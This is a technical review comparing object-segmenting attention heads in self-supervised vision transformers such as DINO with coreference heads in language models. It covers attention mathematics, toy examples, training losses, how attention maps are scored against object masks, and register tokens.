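# Object-segmenting attention in self-supervised vision transformers and coreference heads in language models

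## Attention heads, grouping and reference

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models and many image models. It lets each part of the input take in information from other parts, with weights that depend on the input and on what the network learned in training. Many heads follow simple patterns, such as always attending to the previous word, while others correspond to something a person would recognise.

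Some attention heads in image models and language models seem surprisingly alike. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron et al., 2021) reported that in image models trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, some heads pick out the objects in a picture. In language models, some heads link a pronoun or a name to an earlier mention of the same person or thing. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) reported one such head in BERT.

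A dog in a photograph covers many small squares of the image, and a person in a story is mentioned in many scattered words. In both cases an attention head seems to collect the pieces. It is unclear whether the two kinds of head do the same job, because no published study seems to have put both through the same test. Any comparison therefore has to combine results from separate experiments on different models. It also needs a definition of "collecting the pieces", which depends on what a head computes.

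### From images and sentences to tokens

A transformer takes in a list of vectors, one for each token. For text, a tokeniser splits the sentence into words and pieces of words. About 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data were split into several tokens. To get attention weights between whole words, they added up the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them. BERT's input also has a [CLS] token at the start and a separator token at the end of each stretch of text.

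*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard method for applying transformers to images. The method cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P \times P$ pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector, and the network adds a second vector for the patch's position. At the start of training, these position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. The input also includes a [CLS] token, which corresponds to no patch and whose final vector summarises the whole image.

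A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 197 tokens with 16-pixel patches (196 patches plus a class token) and 785 with 8-pixel patches. A dog that fills a quarter of the image takes up about 49 tokens at the larger patch size and 196 at the smaller. Nothing in the input marks those tokens as belonging together. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) argue that because the token is the smallest unit, any grouping of features into objects must lie in relations between tokens, and that attention is the only step at which the tokens of a vision transformer interact.

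### What one head computes

Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query sets what the token looks for, the key is what other tokens' queries match against, and the value is what the token passes on. Then

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, r_i .$$

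The first expression is the softmax formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). It turns the match between query $i$ and every key into positive weights that sum to one. Each query and key vector has $d_k$ entries. Vectors with more entries tend to have larger dot products, which would push nearly all the weight onto one token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counteracts this. Row $i$ of the matrix $A$ is the attention map of token $i$.

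Queries and keys come from different matrices, so $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$ can differ. For example, "she" can attend strongly to "Mary" while "Mary" hardly attends to "she". Each row of $A$ sums to one, so a head has to distribute its full attention weight even when no token fits.

A head's attention map, computed using $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determines which tokens the head reads from. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it writes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that these two functions are completely separable. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output $h_i$ to the running vector of token $i$.

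Suppose that "she" puts all its attention weight on "Mary". If $W_O W_V$ copies the part of Mary's vector that encodes the name, later layers can identify who "she" refers to. If it copies only gender and number, they can check agreement and little else. If it writes the negative of the name, the head may make "Mary" a less likely next word. The attention map is identical in all three cases. The negative case is plausible, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads that read information and write back its negative, which would delete it.

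### Grouping, selecting, pointing and binding

*Grouping* means representing which tokens belong together and which do not. It is a relation between pairs of tokens, "$i$ is in the same group as $j$", and it must be symmetric (if $i$ goes with $j$, then $j$ goes with $i$) and transitive (if $i$ goes with $j$ and $j$ with $k$, then $i$ goes with $k$). Every token also goes with itself, so grouping is an equivalence relation, which divides the tokens into non-overlapping groups.

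The relation between patches is lying on the same object. Li and colleagues name it IsSameObject and try to read it from the vectors of trained networks. They call the ability behind it object binding, a slightly unfortunate name because work on language models uses "binding" for something else. The relation between words is coreference. *On Coreferring*, by van Deemter and Kibble, defines two expressions as coreferring if and only if they have the same referent, which makes coreference an equivalence relation.

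Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are, is symmetric by its formula. Li and colleagues also built their probes (small classifiers that read a property from a model's vectors) to be symmetric, so a symmetric result from either measure is not a discovery. Transitivity is harder to satisfy, and both fields have had trouble with it. *Narrowing the Modeling Gap* (Rahman and Ng, 2014) describes coreference classifiers that judge mentions in pairs and can accept A with B and B with C, but reject A with C. In vision, *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) measures how a same-object probe's score for two patches of one object changes as the distance between them grows. On large objects in DINOv3, a later model of the DINO family, the average probability falls from 0.74 for near neighbours to 0.50 for patches more than about 22 steps apart. Such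 a probe can easily link a dog's nose to its shoulder and its shoulder to its tail, but not its nose to its tail.

*Foreground selection* achieves less than grouping because it separates salient objects from the background but not from one another. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) distinguishes the two in its account of human vision, which separates the features of objects from the background and also groups those features.

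*Pointing to an antecedent* links a later expression to the earlier one it refers back to. Van Deemter and Kibble argue that anaphora, where one expression depends on another for its interpretation, differs from coreference because no expression is its own antecedent, the relation doesn't run both ways, and it isn't transitive. Either relation can hold without the other. "President Clinton" and "Hillary Rodham's husband" corefer, though neither needs the other for its interpretation. In "Every TV network reported its profits", the word "its" has an antecedent but doesn't corefer with it. If both phrases referred to the set of all networks, the sentence would mean that every network reported every network's profits.

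*Entity binding* links an entity to its own attributes rather than another entity's. Li and colleagues give the example of Alice, who lives in Shanghai. A language model has to keep Shanghai attached to Alice when the same text places Bob in another city. This relation joins different kinds of things, and chaining it would be a mistake. If Alice and Bob both live in Shanghai, a chain through the city would treat them as the same person.

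### Two dogs, Mary and Ann

A small example shows the differences. An image has six patches, with two on dog A, two on dog B and two on grass. Each patch has a key with two coordinates, the first for "dog or not" and the second for "which dog". Dog A's patches have the key $(1, 1)$, dog B's have $(1, -1)$ and the grass has $(0, 0)$. To keep the arithmetic short, the example omits the [CLS] token's own key and assumes the queries are already divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

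If the [CLS] token has the query $(2, 0)$, every dog patch scores 2 and every grass patch scores 0. After the softmax, its attention map over the six patches is

$$(0.234,\; 0.234,\; 0.234,\; 0.234,\; 0.032,\; 0.032).$$

A cut-off anywhere between 0.032 and 0.234 separates the dogs from the grass, but no cut-off separates the dogs from each other. A different query, such as $(2, 1)$, would give dog A more weight than dog B, but a cut-off on that map would still produce only two sets, either dog A and everything else or both dogs and the grass. One map with one cut-off gives each patch only a yes-or-no label. Several heads with different queries could together distinguish more groups, and Caron and colleagues show heads in the last layer of a DINO model that attend to different objects or parts.

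Now let the patches supply the queries and leave the keys as they were. Dog A's patches get the query $(2, 2)$, dog B's get $(2, -2)$ and the grass gets $(-4, 0)$. Each patch then scores 4 points higher with its own kind than with anything else, and the matrix of weights is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} .48 & .48 & .01 & .01 & .01 & .01\\ .48 & .48 & .01 & .01 & .01 & .01\\ .01 & .01 & .48 & .48 & .01 & .01\\ .01 & .01 & .48 & .48 & .01 & .01\\ .01 & .01 & .01 & .01 & .48 & .48\\ .01 & .01 & .01 & .01 & .48 & .48 \end{pmatrix}.$$

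With a cut-off of 0.1, this relation is symmetric and transitive, with three blocks, so it is grouping in the full sense. The keys contained the "which dog" coordinate, but the [CLS] query had a zero there. A [CLS] map that merges two dogs is therefore not evidence that the network fails to distinguish them.

Real networks show something similar, at least in their vectors. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) compared every pair of patch vectors in DINOv3. The resulting similarity matrix has visible blocks for the distinct objects in the scene, but it doesn't contain the attention weights of any head.

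For the text, take "Mary thanked Ann. Then Mary went home, because she was tired." It has four mentions in the order Mary, Ann, Mary, she, and "she" is Mary. Imagine a head that points each mention to the most recent earlier mention of the same person. With one row for each attending mention and a 1 for each pointer, this gives

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

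The first two rows are empty because the first "Mary" and "Ann" have no antecedent (in a real head their weight would go to some irrelevant token). $L$ links "she" to the second "Mary" and has no link from "she" to the first. That link appears only in $L^2$, the matrix for following two pointers in a row. Combine $L$ and $L^2$ with their mirror images, let every mention go with itself, and the groups come out:

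$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&1&1\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 1&0&1&1\\ 1&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All three mentions of Mary are together and Ann is alone.

Some coreference systems build groups of mentions from links between pairs. *Learning Global Features for Coreference Resolution* (2016) calls the task fundamentally one of clustering, but explains that many systems predict a single antecedent for each mention because predicting an entire clustering at once is computationally intractable. The system in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (2017) assigns each stretch of text one earlier antecedent or none, then groups all the stretches that these links connect.

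A coreference program has an explicit step that joins linked mentions into a group, but a language model would have to do this across layers. A head in one layer could copy Mary's identity from the first "Mary" to the second, and a head in a later layer could copy it from there to "she". The two copies can't happen in the same layer, because attention from "she" uses the second "Mary" vector as it was before that layer's update. So heads that link pairs of mentions could well help group them in a deep network, but the attention map of a single head would never show the grouping.

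### When attention can only run backwards

Most current language models are decoders, which predict the next token from the ones before it. Vaswani and colleagues let each position in a decoder attend only to itself and earlier positions. They set the scores of later positions to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which makes their attention weights zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the resulting attention matrix as lower triangular, meaning that every entry above the diagonal is zero.

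In such a model "Mary" cannot attend to a later "she", whatever the head is for. A head that groups the mentions perfectly would also look one-way. For the sentence about Mary and Ann, its weights would be the lower half of $G$, with each row scaled to sum to one:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&0&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac13&0&\tfrac13&\tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This differs from pointing in the last row, where a grouping head spreads the attention weight of "she" across all the mentions of Mary so far, while a pointing head puts it on one.

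BERT and the vision transformers discussed above have no such mask, so the direction of attention could be more informative there, but it still needs careful interpretation. For nearly all of the grammatical relations that Clark and colleagues list, the best head attends from the dependent word to the word that governs it. They suggest this is simply because a dependent has exactly one governing word, whereas a governing word can have several dependents. It is easier to concentrate a softmax row on a single target than to spread it across several.

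### Five questions to put to a head

The toy example suggests what to find out about any head before calling it a grouping head.

1. Which token supplies the query? The same keys can give a two-way split for the [CLS] token and separate blocks for the patches.
2. Does the relation behave like a group? Transitivity is the condition to check, since symmetry may come from the measuring method and a mask may rule it out.
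3. Does it track the individual, or only its class or name? Two dogs of one breed are the test for images. For text it would be two different women called Mary.
4. What does the head write into the token that attends?
5. What fails when someone removes it?

A head that links "Mary" to "Mary" may only be matching identical words, and it would do very well on texts in which every name belongs to one person. In images, Singal found that a probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. For a plain similarity measure, the gap was about 5 or 6 points. The relation the probe decodes therefore partly reflects the objects' class, and only partly their individual identity.

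The fifth question is complicated by the possibility that a single head may be the wrong thing to remove. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on artificial sequences for which the right computation is known in advance. The task fixes only the heads' total contribution, so separate computations need not be in separate heads. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a comparable case in a model that has to complete an ambiguous shape as convex or concave. Later heads have opposing effects, and the preference for convex shapes emerges only from their sum.

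### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The weakest evidence is an attention map that matches what a person expects. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention goes to the separator token, but Clark and colleagues estimated that changing those weights would change BERT's output very little. They suspect that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply. Matches also need to be compared with a baseline. One BERT head finds the noun that another noun modifies with 70.4% accuracy, but always guessing the next word scores 70.2%.

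A probe provides stronger evidence, because it can show that a model's vectors contain a piece of information. Its accuracy, too, has to be compared with a baseline. The best same-object probe of Li and colleagues reached 90.2% accuracy, but always answering "different" already scores 72.6%, since most pairs of patches lie on different objects. Results also depend on the type of probe. Singal tried three families of probe on DINOv3, and the fall in same-object probability from near to far patches ranged from 0.19 to 0.44. The probability fell with all three, so the fall itself is believable, but the estimates of its size are unreliable. Even when a probe is accurate, the network may never use the information it detects.

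Ablation tests whether a model uses a component by removing or scrambling it and measuring what gets worse. When Li and colleagues shuffled the same-object part of the vectors among the patches of an image, a standard score for segmenting individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The drop shows that the shuffled part held useful information. It doesn't quite show that this information was about grouping, because shuffling also destroys any other information in the same directions. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between object binding and performance on later tasks.

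Activation patching is a stronger test because researchers can use it to predict a specific change, not just damage. A researcher runs a language model on the sentence about Mary and Ann, followed by "The tired one was", and then on the same text with the two names swapped, where the right completion is "Ann". The researcher then replaces a head's output at "she" in the first run with its output from the second. If the completion switches from "Mary" to "Ann", that output carried the identity of the referent, because damage alone would not be expected to cause that particular switch. Li and colleagues describe a related result for entity binding, in which Feng and Steinhardt and later researchers swapped which attribute went with which person by editing a code in a language model's vectors.

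This order is a rule of thumb. A probe with good controls can give better evidence than a poorly designed ablation. A patch that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because other heads may carry the same information.

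## DINO: attention from the [CLS] token

In the last layer of a vision transformer trained with DINO, the attention map of the [CLS] token often follows the outline of an object quite closely, even though the network was not given outlines to learn from. Caron and colleagues kept the name "class token" from earlier work, although DINO does not use the token to predict a class. Whether its maps are evidence of grouping depends on what the training rewards and on how one scores them.

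### How the training works

DINO stands for self-distillation with no labels. In ordinary distillation, a student network learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher network that is already trained. DINO instead starts with two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. It trains the student to imitate the teacher's outputs and slowly moves the teacher's weights toward the student's.

DINO cuts two global crops and several local crops from each image. The global crops typically cover more than half of the image and measure 224 pixels on a side, while the local crops cover less than half and measure 96 pixels on a side. DINO also randomly changes the colours and sharpness of the crops. The student processes all the crops, and the teacher processes only the global ones.

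On top of each network, a few extra layers turn the final [CLS] vector into $K = 65{,}536$ numbers. These outputs have no meaning fixed in advance, so they are a bit like categories that take shape during training. Write $g_s(x)$ and $g_t(x)$ for the student's and the teacher's outputs on crop $x$. A softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$P_s(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_s(x)}{\tau_s}\right), \qquad P_t(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t(x) - c}{\tau_t}\right).$$

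The loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities for a global crop and the student's probabilities for every other crop of the same image:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{x \in \{x_1, x_2\}} \; \sum_{x' \neq x} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t(x)_k \, \log P_s(x')_k .$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the global crops. With six local crops, there are 14 comparisons per image. The loss is low if the student's probabilities for a crop of a dog's ear match the teacher's probabilities for the whole dog.

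Only the student learns from this loss. After each step, the teacher's weights move a little towards the student's, by the rule $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda \theta_t + (1 - \lambda)\theta_s$. During training, $\lambda$ rises from 0.996 to 1, so the teacher at first covers 0.4% of the distance at each step. This slow averaging has a large effect on accuracy. Caron and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and then classified new photographs by the labels of the training photographs with the most similar [CLS] vectors. Accuracy was 72.8% with the averaged teacher and 66.6% when the teacher was the student from the previous pass through the data. When the teacher was a plain copy of the current student, accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing.

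The last result is a case of collapse, in which both networks produce the same output for every image. This is the easiest way for their outputs to match, and the loss does not penalize it. DINO prevents collapse by centering and sharpening the teacher's output.

Sharpening uses a low temperature $\tau_t$, which makes the probabilities more extreme. Suppose $K$ were 3 and the raw outputs were $(0.2, 0.1, 0)$. With the student's temperature of 0.1, the softmax gives $(0.67, 0.24, 0.09)$. With the teacher's starting temperature of 0.04, it gives $(0.92, 0.08, 0.01)$. Centering subtracts $c$, a running average of the teacher's outputs over many images. If the first output is about 0.2 for nearly every image and the other two average about 0, $c$ is close to $(0.2, 0, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0, 0.1, 0)$. The teacher's probabilities become $(0.07, 0.86, 0.07)$, so an output that is high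 for nearly every image no longer gets the highest probability.

Training was stable with both centering and sharpening. With sharpening alone, one output came to dominate for all images, and with centering alone, all the outputs became equally likely.

The loss is computed only from [CLS] vectors. The patches have no targets of their own, so the loss affects them only because the [CLS] token attends to them.

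### Why small crops might favour objects

In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, one local crop might show the dog's head and another a hind leg and some grass. For both, the student has to match the teacher's output for a crop showing most of the picture. The [CLS] token averages information from the patches it attends to. If it attended evenly to all of them, its output would vary with the amount of lawn in each crop, whereas attending to the dog would keep its output steadier.

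Grass appears in most of the crops too, so consistency across crops isn't enough to single out the dog. Centering probably matters because it pushes the outputs to differ between images, and animals vary more from photograph to photograph than lawns do. So the training may well reward a [CLS] token for attending to objects.

This is an interpretation. Caron and colleagues say that the crops encourage "local-to-global" correspondences, but that claim is about the [CLS] token's output, not the patches it attends to. Their measurements are evidence against the part of the interpretation about small crops.

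### Scoring a map against a mask

Caron and colleagues measured how well the maps matched the objects in the validation images of PASCAL VOC12, which come with object outlines. They used a ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, 12 layers and six heads per layer. They turned a [CLS] map from the last layer into a mask by keeping the highest-weighted patches that together held 60% of the attention. They then compared this mask with the true one by Jaccard similarity.

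A small grid shows what the score rewards. Suppose an image has 16 patches and a dog covers the six in bold. The numbers are percentages of one head's attention:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 & 1\\ 2 & \mathbf{18} & \mathbf{14} & 3\\ 2 & \mathbf{15} & \mathbf{5} & 12\\ 2 & \mathbf{11} & \mathbf{8} & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four largest weights are 18, 15, 14 and 12, which add up to 59, just short of 60. Adding the next patch, which has a weight of 11, brings the total to 70. The mask then has five patches, four on the dog and one on the background. The mask and the dog together cover seven patches, so the Jaccard similarity is $4/7$, or about 0.57.

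With a cut-off of 80%, the mask also includes the patches with 8 and 5, so it covers the whole dog plus the one background patch, and the score rises to $6/7$, or 0.86. The main text of the paper gives the cut-off as 60%, but an appendix gives 80% for the same scores. Either way, all the networks went through the same procedure.

An even map would score roughly 0.3, because it would keep ten of the 16 patches and about four of those would lie on the dog by chance. A head with 60% of its attention on the dog's face alone would keep one patch and score only $1/6$, even though that patch lies on the dog.

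The scores for ViT-S/16, as percentages, were:

| Training | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 |
| Supervised, with ImageNet labels | 27.3 |
| DINO | 45.9 |
| DINO without local crops | 45.1 |
| MoCo-v2 | 46.3 |
| SwAV | 46.8 |
| BYOL | 47.8 |

The gap between DINO (45.9) and the supervised network (27.3) is large, and even larger with 8-pixel patches (44.7 against 23.7). But the supervised network scores hardly better than random weights, and DINO's score still indicates a fairly rough fit. Caron and colleagues note that the maps are smooth and that training does not optimise them to produce a mask.

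The lower half of the table is evidence against the small-crop explanation. DINO's score fell by less than one point without the small crops. MoCo-v2, SwAV and BYOL, which also learn without labels by comparing different views of an image, all scored slightly higher than DINO. These results are still consistent with a weaker explanation, in which matching any two views of the same image is enough. The small crops did help DINO recognise what an image shows, since its accuracy in the nearest-neighbour test fell from 72.8% to 67.9% without them.

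### What choosing the best head does

All these scores are for the best head, but it is unclear from the paper whether Caron and colleagues chose one head for the whole dataset or a new one for each image. If the scores of six heads on an image varied independently, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best head would beat the average head by about 13 points through luck alone. Choosing a head for each image, which requires the true mask, would add this gain to the reported score, while choosing one for the whole dataset would add very little of it.

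Selecting the best head affects the comparison between networks less than it affects the absolute scores, because every network was scored on its best head. The comparison still favors networks whose heads differ more from one another, since they gain more from the selection. The table supports the claim that the last layer of a DINO network has a head whose map roughly covers the foreground, but not the broader claim that attention in DINO networks segments images, which would have to hold for typical heads.

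### Other training methods and earlier layers

Judging a supervised network by its last layer may also be unfair. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six vision transformers of the same size (ViT-B/16, with 12 layers of 12 heads) at every layer. One learned from labels and one, CLIP, from image captions. DINO and MoCo-v3 learned by comparing views of an image. MAE and BEiT learned to fill in hidden patches, MAE with pixel values and BEiT with codes from a fixed visual vocabulary. The study used the same 60% rule and compared the mask from the best head in each layer with outlines from the PartImageNet dataset.

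In all six networks, the match with the foreground levelled off around layers 3 to 6. MoCo, MAE and BEiT produced maps about as good as DINO's. For the supervised network and CLIP, the match dropped sharply around the middle of the network, where attention turned into sparse patterns that repeat across heads and layers and seem to have no spatial meaning. Walmer and colleagues suspect that by then these networks have finished parsing the scene and use the remaining layers to reach a decision. So the supervised network does separate foreground from background in its earlier layers, and the 27.3 in the table describes only its last layer.

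MAE's best heads find the foreground even though MAE never compares two views of an image and its [CLS] token is a placeholder with no training objective. This is hard to explain if the attention maps come from matching views. Their cause must be more general than DINO's loss, perhaps just that objects are useful for predicting almost anything about a picture.

Part of the score may come from a bias toward the middle of the image. When Walmer and colleagues averaged the [CLS] maps of DINO and MoCo over 5,000 photographs, they got central blobs, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. A head that always attended there would therefore score some points. Random weights don't control for this, and a fixed central blob would be a tougher baseline. The bias can't explain the whole score, since individual maps follow the outlines of particular objects, but it could account for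 some of the gap between 22 and 46.

Walmer and colleagues also replaced the [CLS] map with the average of the maps of all the patches, and the masks were about equally good. This points to selection by the patches rather than grouping. In a head that groups perfectly, each patch spreads its attention evenly over its own group. A patch in a group of $n$ then receives $1/n$ from each of $n$ patches, which adds up to 1 whatever the size of the group, so the average map is flat. In the matrix for the two dogs and the grass, for example, every column adds up to 1, so each of the six patches gets an average of $1/6$. If the average stands out on the foreground, many background patches must be attending to the foreground too. This conclusion applies only to the heads that gave the best masks, and other heads in the same layer could behave differently.

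### Heads for faces, bodies and backgrounds

Studying only the best head also leaves out what the others do. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) studied the other heads most systematically, by comparing them with human gaze in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*. They trained 36 ViT-S/16 networks with 4, 8 or 12 layers, half with DINO and half with labels. They fed the networks 77 seconds of film and television clips, frame by frame, and took the peak of each head's [CLS] map as its gaze position. They compared these positions with eye-tracking data from 104 people who had watched the same clips.

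The best heads of the 12-layer DINO networks were close to the typical gaze of adults. Their distance from it did not differ significantly from that of the 27 adults without autism ($p = 0.10$), whereas the supervised networks were much further away. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the heads match adult gaze, and the result again covers only selected heads, the top five in each network. The similarity held up better for drama than for cartoons or nature films.

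For grouping, the more useful part is what Yamamoto and colleagues did next. They took the 144 heads in the layers that were closest to human gaze (layers 7 and 8 of the 8-layer DINO networks, 9 and 10 of the 12-layer ones) and clustered them by the similarity of their attention maps. This step made no use of the gaze data, apart from the choice of layers. Three clusters came out:

- 24 heads attend to faces, with a peak on the main character.
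- 92 heads attend to whole figures, with sharp contours against the background.
- 28 heads attend to the background.

The clusters combine results from 12 separately trained networks, so the division is probably not specific to one training run. It also appeared in still photographs of animals, including elephants and a rhinoceros beetle.

The attention maps of the 92 whole-figure heads most resemble the famous DINO pictures. When a frame contains several people, each map covers all of their bodies together. It separates people from furniture but doesn't show where one person ends and the next begins.

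The face heads are more selective. In one clip of two boys talking, the adults' gaze switched between them four times in six seconds, while the face heads stayed mostly on the boy on the right, whose face was larger and turned to the camera. The networks received single frames, without the head and mouth movements that would help a viewer follow the conversation. These heads pick out one individual, apparently because that face is the most prominent. They also responded to the odd one out in simple test patterns, such as a shape of a different colour or size among identical ones, which is consistent with a response to salience.

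### Changing what counts as figure

Neither the Jaccard scores nor the gaze data show that a network uses any of these heads. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* intervenes on heads, but in BEiT, not a DINO network. It used 10,000 synthetic black-and-white images of a dart, a four-sided shape with a notch like an arrowhead. It hid the patches over the notch and had BEiT fill them in. Black patches would turn the dart into a triangle (the convex completion), while white patches would preserve the notch.

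BEiT normally filled in the triangle. To find out which heads contributed, Arnold and Gröbner projected each head's output onto BEiT's visual vocabulary and measured how far it favoured black over white codes. L0H9, a head in the first layer, slightly but consistently favoured the triangle, while L9H6, in a late layer, favoured the notch. They then changed only L0H9, multiplying its output by 0.3. BEiT's predictions crossed the boundary between the two completions, and its reconstructions kept the notch.

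This is causal evidence that a single head can influence which side of a contour the model treats as figure. It is only distantly related to the [CLS] maps, because the intervention acted on the filling-in of hidden patches, in artificial images with one shape on a plain background and no second object to separate from it. The effect may also be less specific than it looks, since a first-layer head feeds every later layer and scaling it down could affect much more than a preference for convex shapes. A comparable experiment on DINO would scale down the whole-figure heads and check whether the [CLS] output contains less information about the object.

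### Stray patches and register tokens

Clean maps like DINO's turned out to be unusual among vision transformers. DINOv2, its 2023 successor, was better at most tasks, but its attention maps had bright spots in the background, often on empty sky or bare wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced the spots to patches whose final vectors are roughly ten times as long as those of other patches. These made up 2.37% of the patches in the largest DINOv2 network. They also found such patches in OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, and in DeiT-III, which learns from labels, but not in the original DINO.

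They worked out what these patches do by training simple classifiers on single patch vectors. A classifier could identify a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. The outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but they held much more information about the image as a whole. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier reached 79.1% accuracy with one random outlier patch, 17.1% with one ordinary patch and 87.3% with the [CLS] token.

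Darcet and colleagues conclude that large networks trained for long enough learn to recognise patches that add no information beyond their neighbours, and reuse them to store global information. Consistent with this, the outliers occur on patches that closely resemble their neighbours. In DINOv2, they appear only in the three largest models, only after a third of the training, and from about layer 15 of 40.

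A high attention weight on a patch may have nothing to do with what the patch shows. The background patch with 12% in the small grid could be an example. Without it, the 60% mask would contain four patches, all on the dog, and the score would rise from 0.57 to 0.67. Choosing a better head would not avoid the problem, because the spots appear in all the heads. The sparse patterns that Walmer and colleagues saw in supervised networks may partly be the same phenomenon.

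Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens to the input, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the network discards at the end. After retraining with registers, the outliers among the patches disappeared, and the registers took over their role. A classifier using only a register reached 71.1% on the aircraft dataset. One register was enough to clear the maps, though most experiments used four. They also ran LOST, a method that finds an object in each image without labels, and counted how often its box overlapped a true one by more than half. On VOC 2007, registers raised this rate from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III, but it fell slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%. The original DINO had scored 61.9% without registers.

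Later work disputes parts of this account. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes the outliers without retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create them. It also notes a parallel in language models, where some tokens with very long vectors receive far more attention than their content warrants. BERT's separator token may be a similar case. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) argues that long vectors are not the root cause of poor maps. DINO has no such outliers but scores 45.3 on the paper's localisation measure, Point-in-Box, not far above the 42.7 of a standard vision transformer that has them. The paper had more success reducing the patches' dependence on global information.

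Whether DINO has outliers also depends on how they are defined. Darcet and colleagues set a fixed cutoff for vector length after seeing two separate groups of patches. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% in each model as outliers, so every model has some, including DINO.

DINOv3 has four registers, and Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that the lengths of its patch vectors stay stable throughout training. But after about 200,000 training steps, the network got worse at segmenting images even as it kept getting better at classifying them. Each patch's vector became similar to those of more and more irrelevant patches, and all the patch vectors drifted towards the [CLS] vector. Global information seems to have been leaking into the patches by another route.

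Siméoni and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to the loss, which they call Gram anchoring:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2 .$$

The rows of $X_S$ are the student's patch vectors, scaled to length one, so $X_S X_S^\top$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. $X_G$ holds the same vectors from an earlier stage of training, before the similarities became noisy. The vectors can change freely as long as their pairwise similarities stay close to the earlier ones. The term took effect after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000.

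This makes the name "DINO" slightly misleading in discussions of grouping. In the original method, patches have no objective of their own. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, explains that DINOv2 adopted a second loss from iBOT, which hides patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's vectors for them. DINOv3 adds a loss on the relations between patches, so its blocks of similar patches did not come from matching [CLS] tokens alone. The training used no labels for which patches belong together, since the target came from an earlier state of the network, but it did preserve the pattern once it had formed.

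### Several objects in one image

A single [CLS] attention map cannot distinguish several objects from one another, so separating two dogs, for example, would require one head to attend to the first and another to the second.

Some pictures suggest that different heads attend to different objects. Caron and colleagues overlay the attention of one layer's heads in different colours, and in their examples one head attends to a small flag and another to partly hidden bushes. Darcet and colleagues show registers that attend to different objects in a scene, although the training did not require this. They say that they selected which registers to show, and neither paper measures how often objects get separate heads.

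The Osaka clusters suggest instead that heads divide by type of content, into faces, figures and background. Nearly two thirds of the heads treat all the figures alike. A flag and a bush are different kinds of things, so heads that specialise by kind could produce those coloured overlays without ever separating two things of the same kind. Six heads also cannot give each of ten people a separate map unless they work in combination.

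The Jaccard score can't settle this, because it compares one mask per image with the ground-truth mask. If the ground truth counts both dogs as foreground, a head whose mask covers both exactly gets a perfect score without separating them. A better test would use photographs of two dogs and check whether different heads attend more to different dogs, more often than the dogs' size and position would predict. On present evidence, the [CLS] maps look like foreground selection, with some heads focusing on the most prominent individual.

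The merging seems to come more from the [CLS] token's query than from a lack of information in the network. Caron and colleagues also plotted last-layer attention using single patches as queries, on randomly chosen images from the COCO dataset. Those maps separate one object from another, at least by eye.

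## Finding objects by comparing patches with one another

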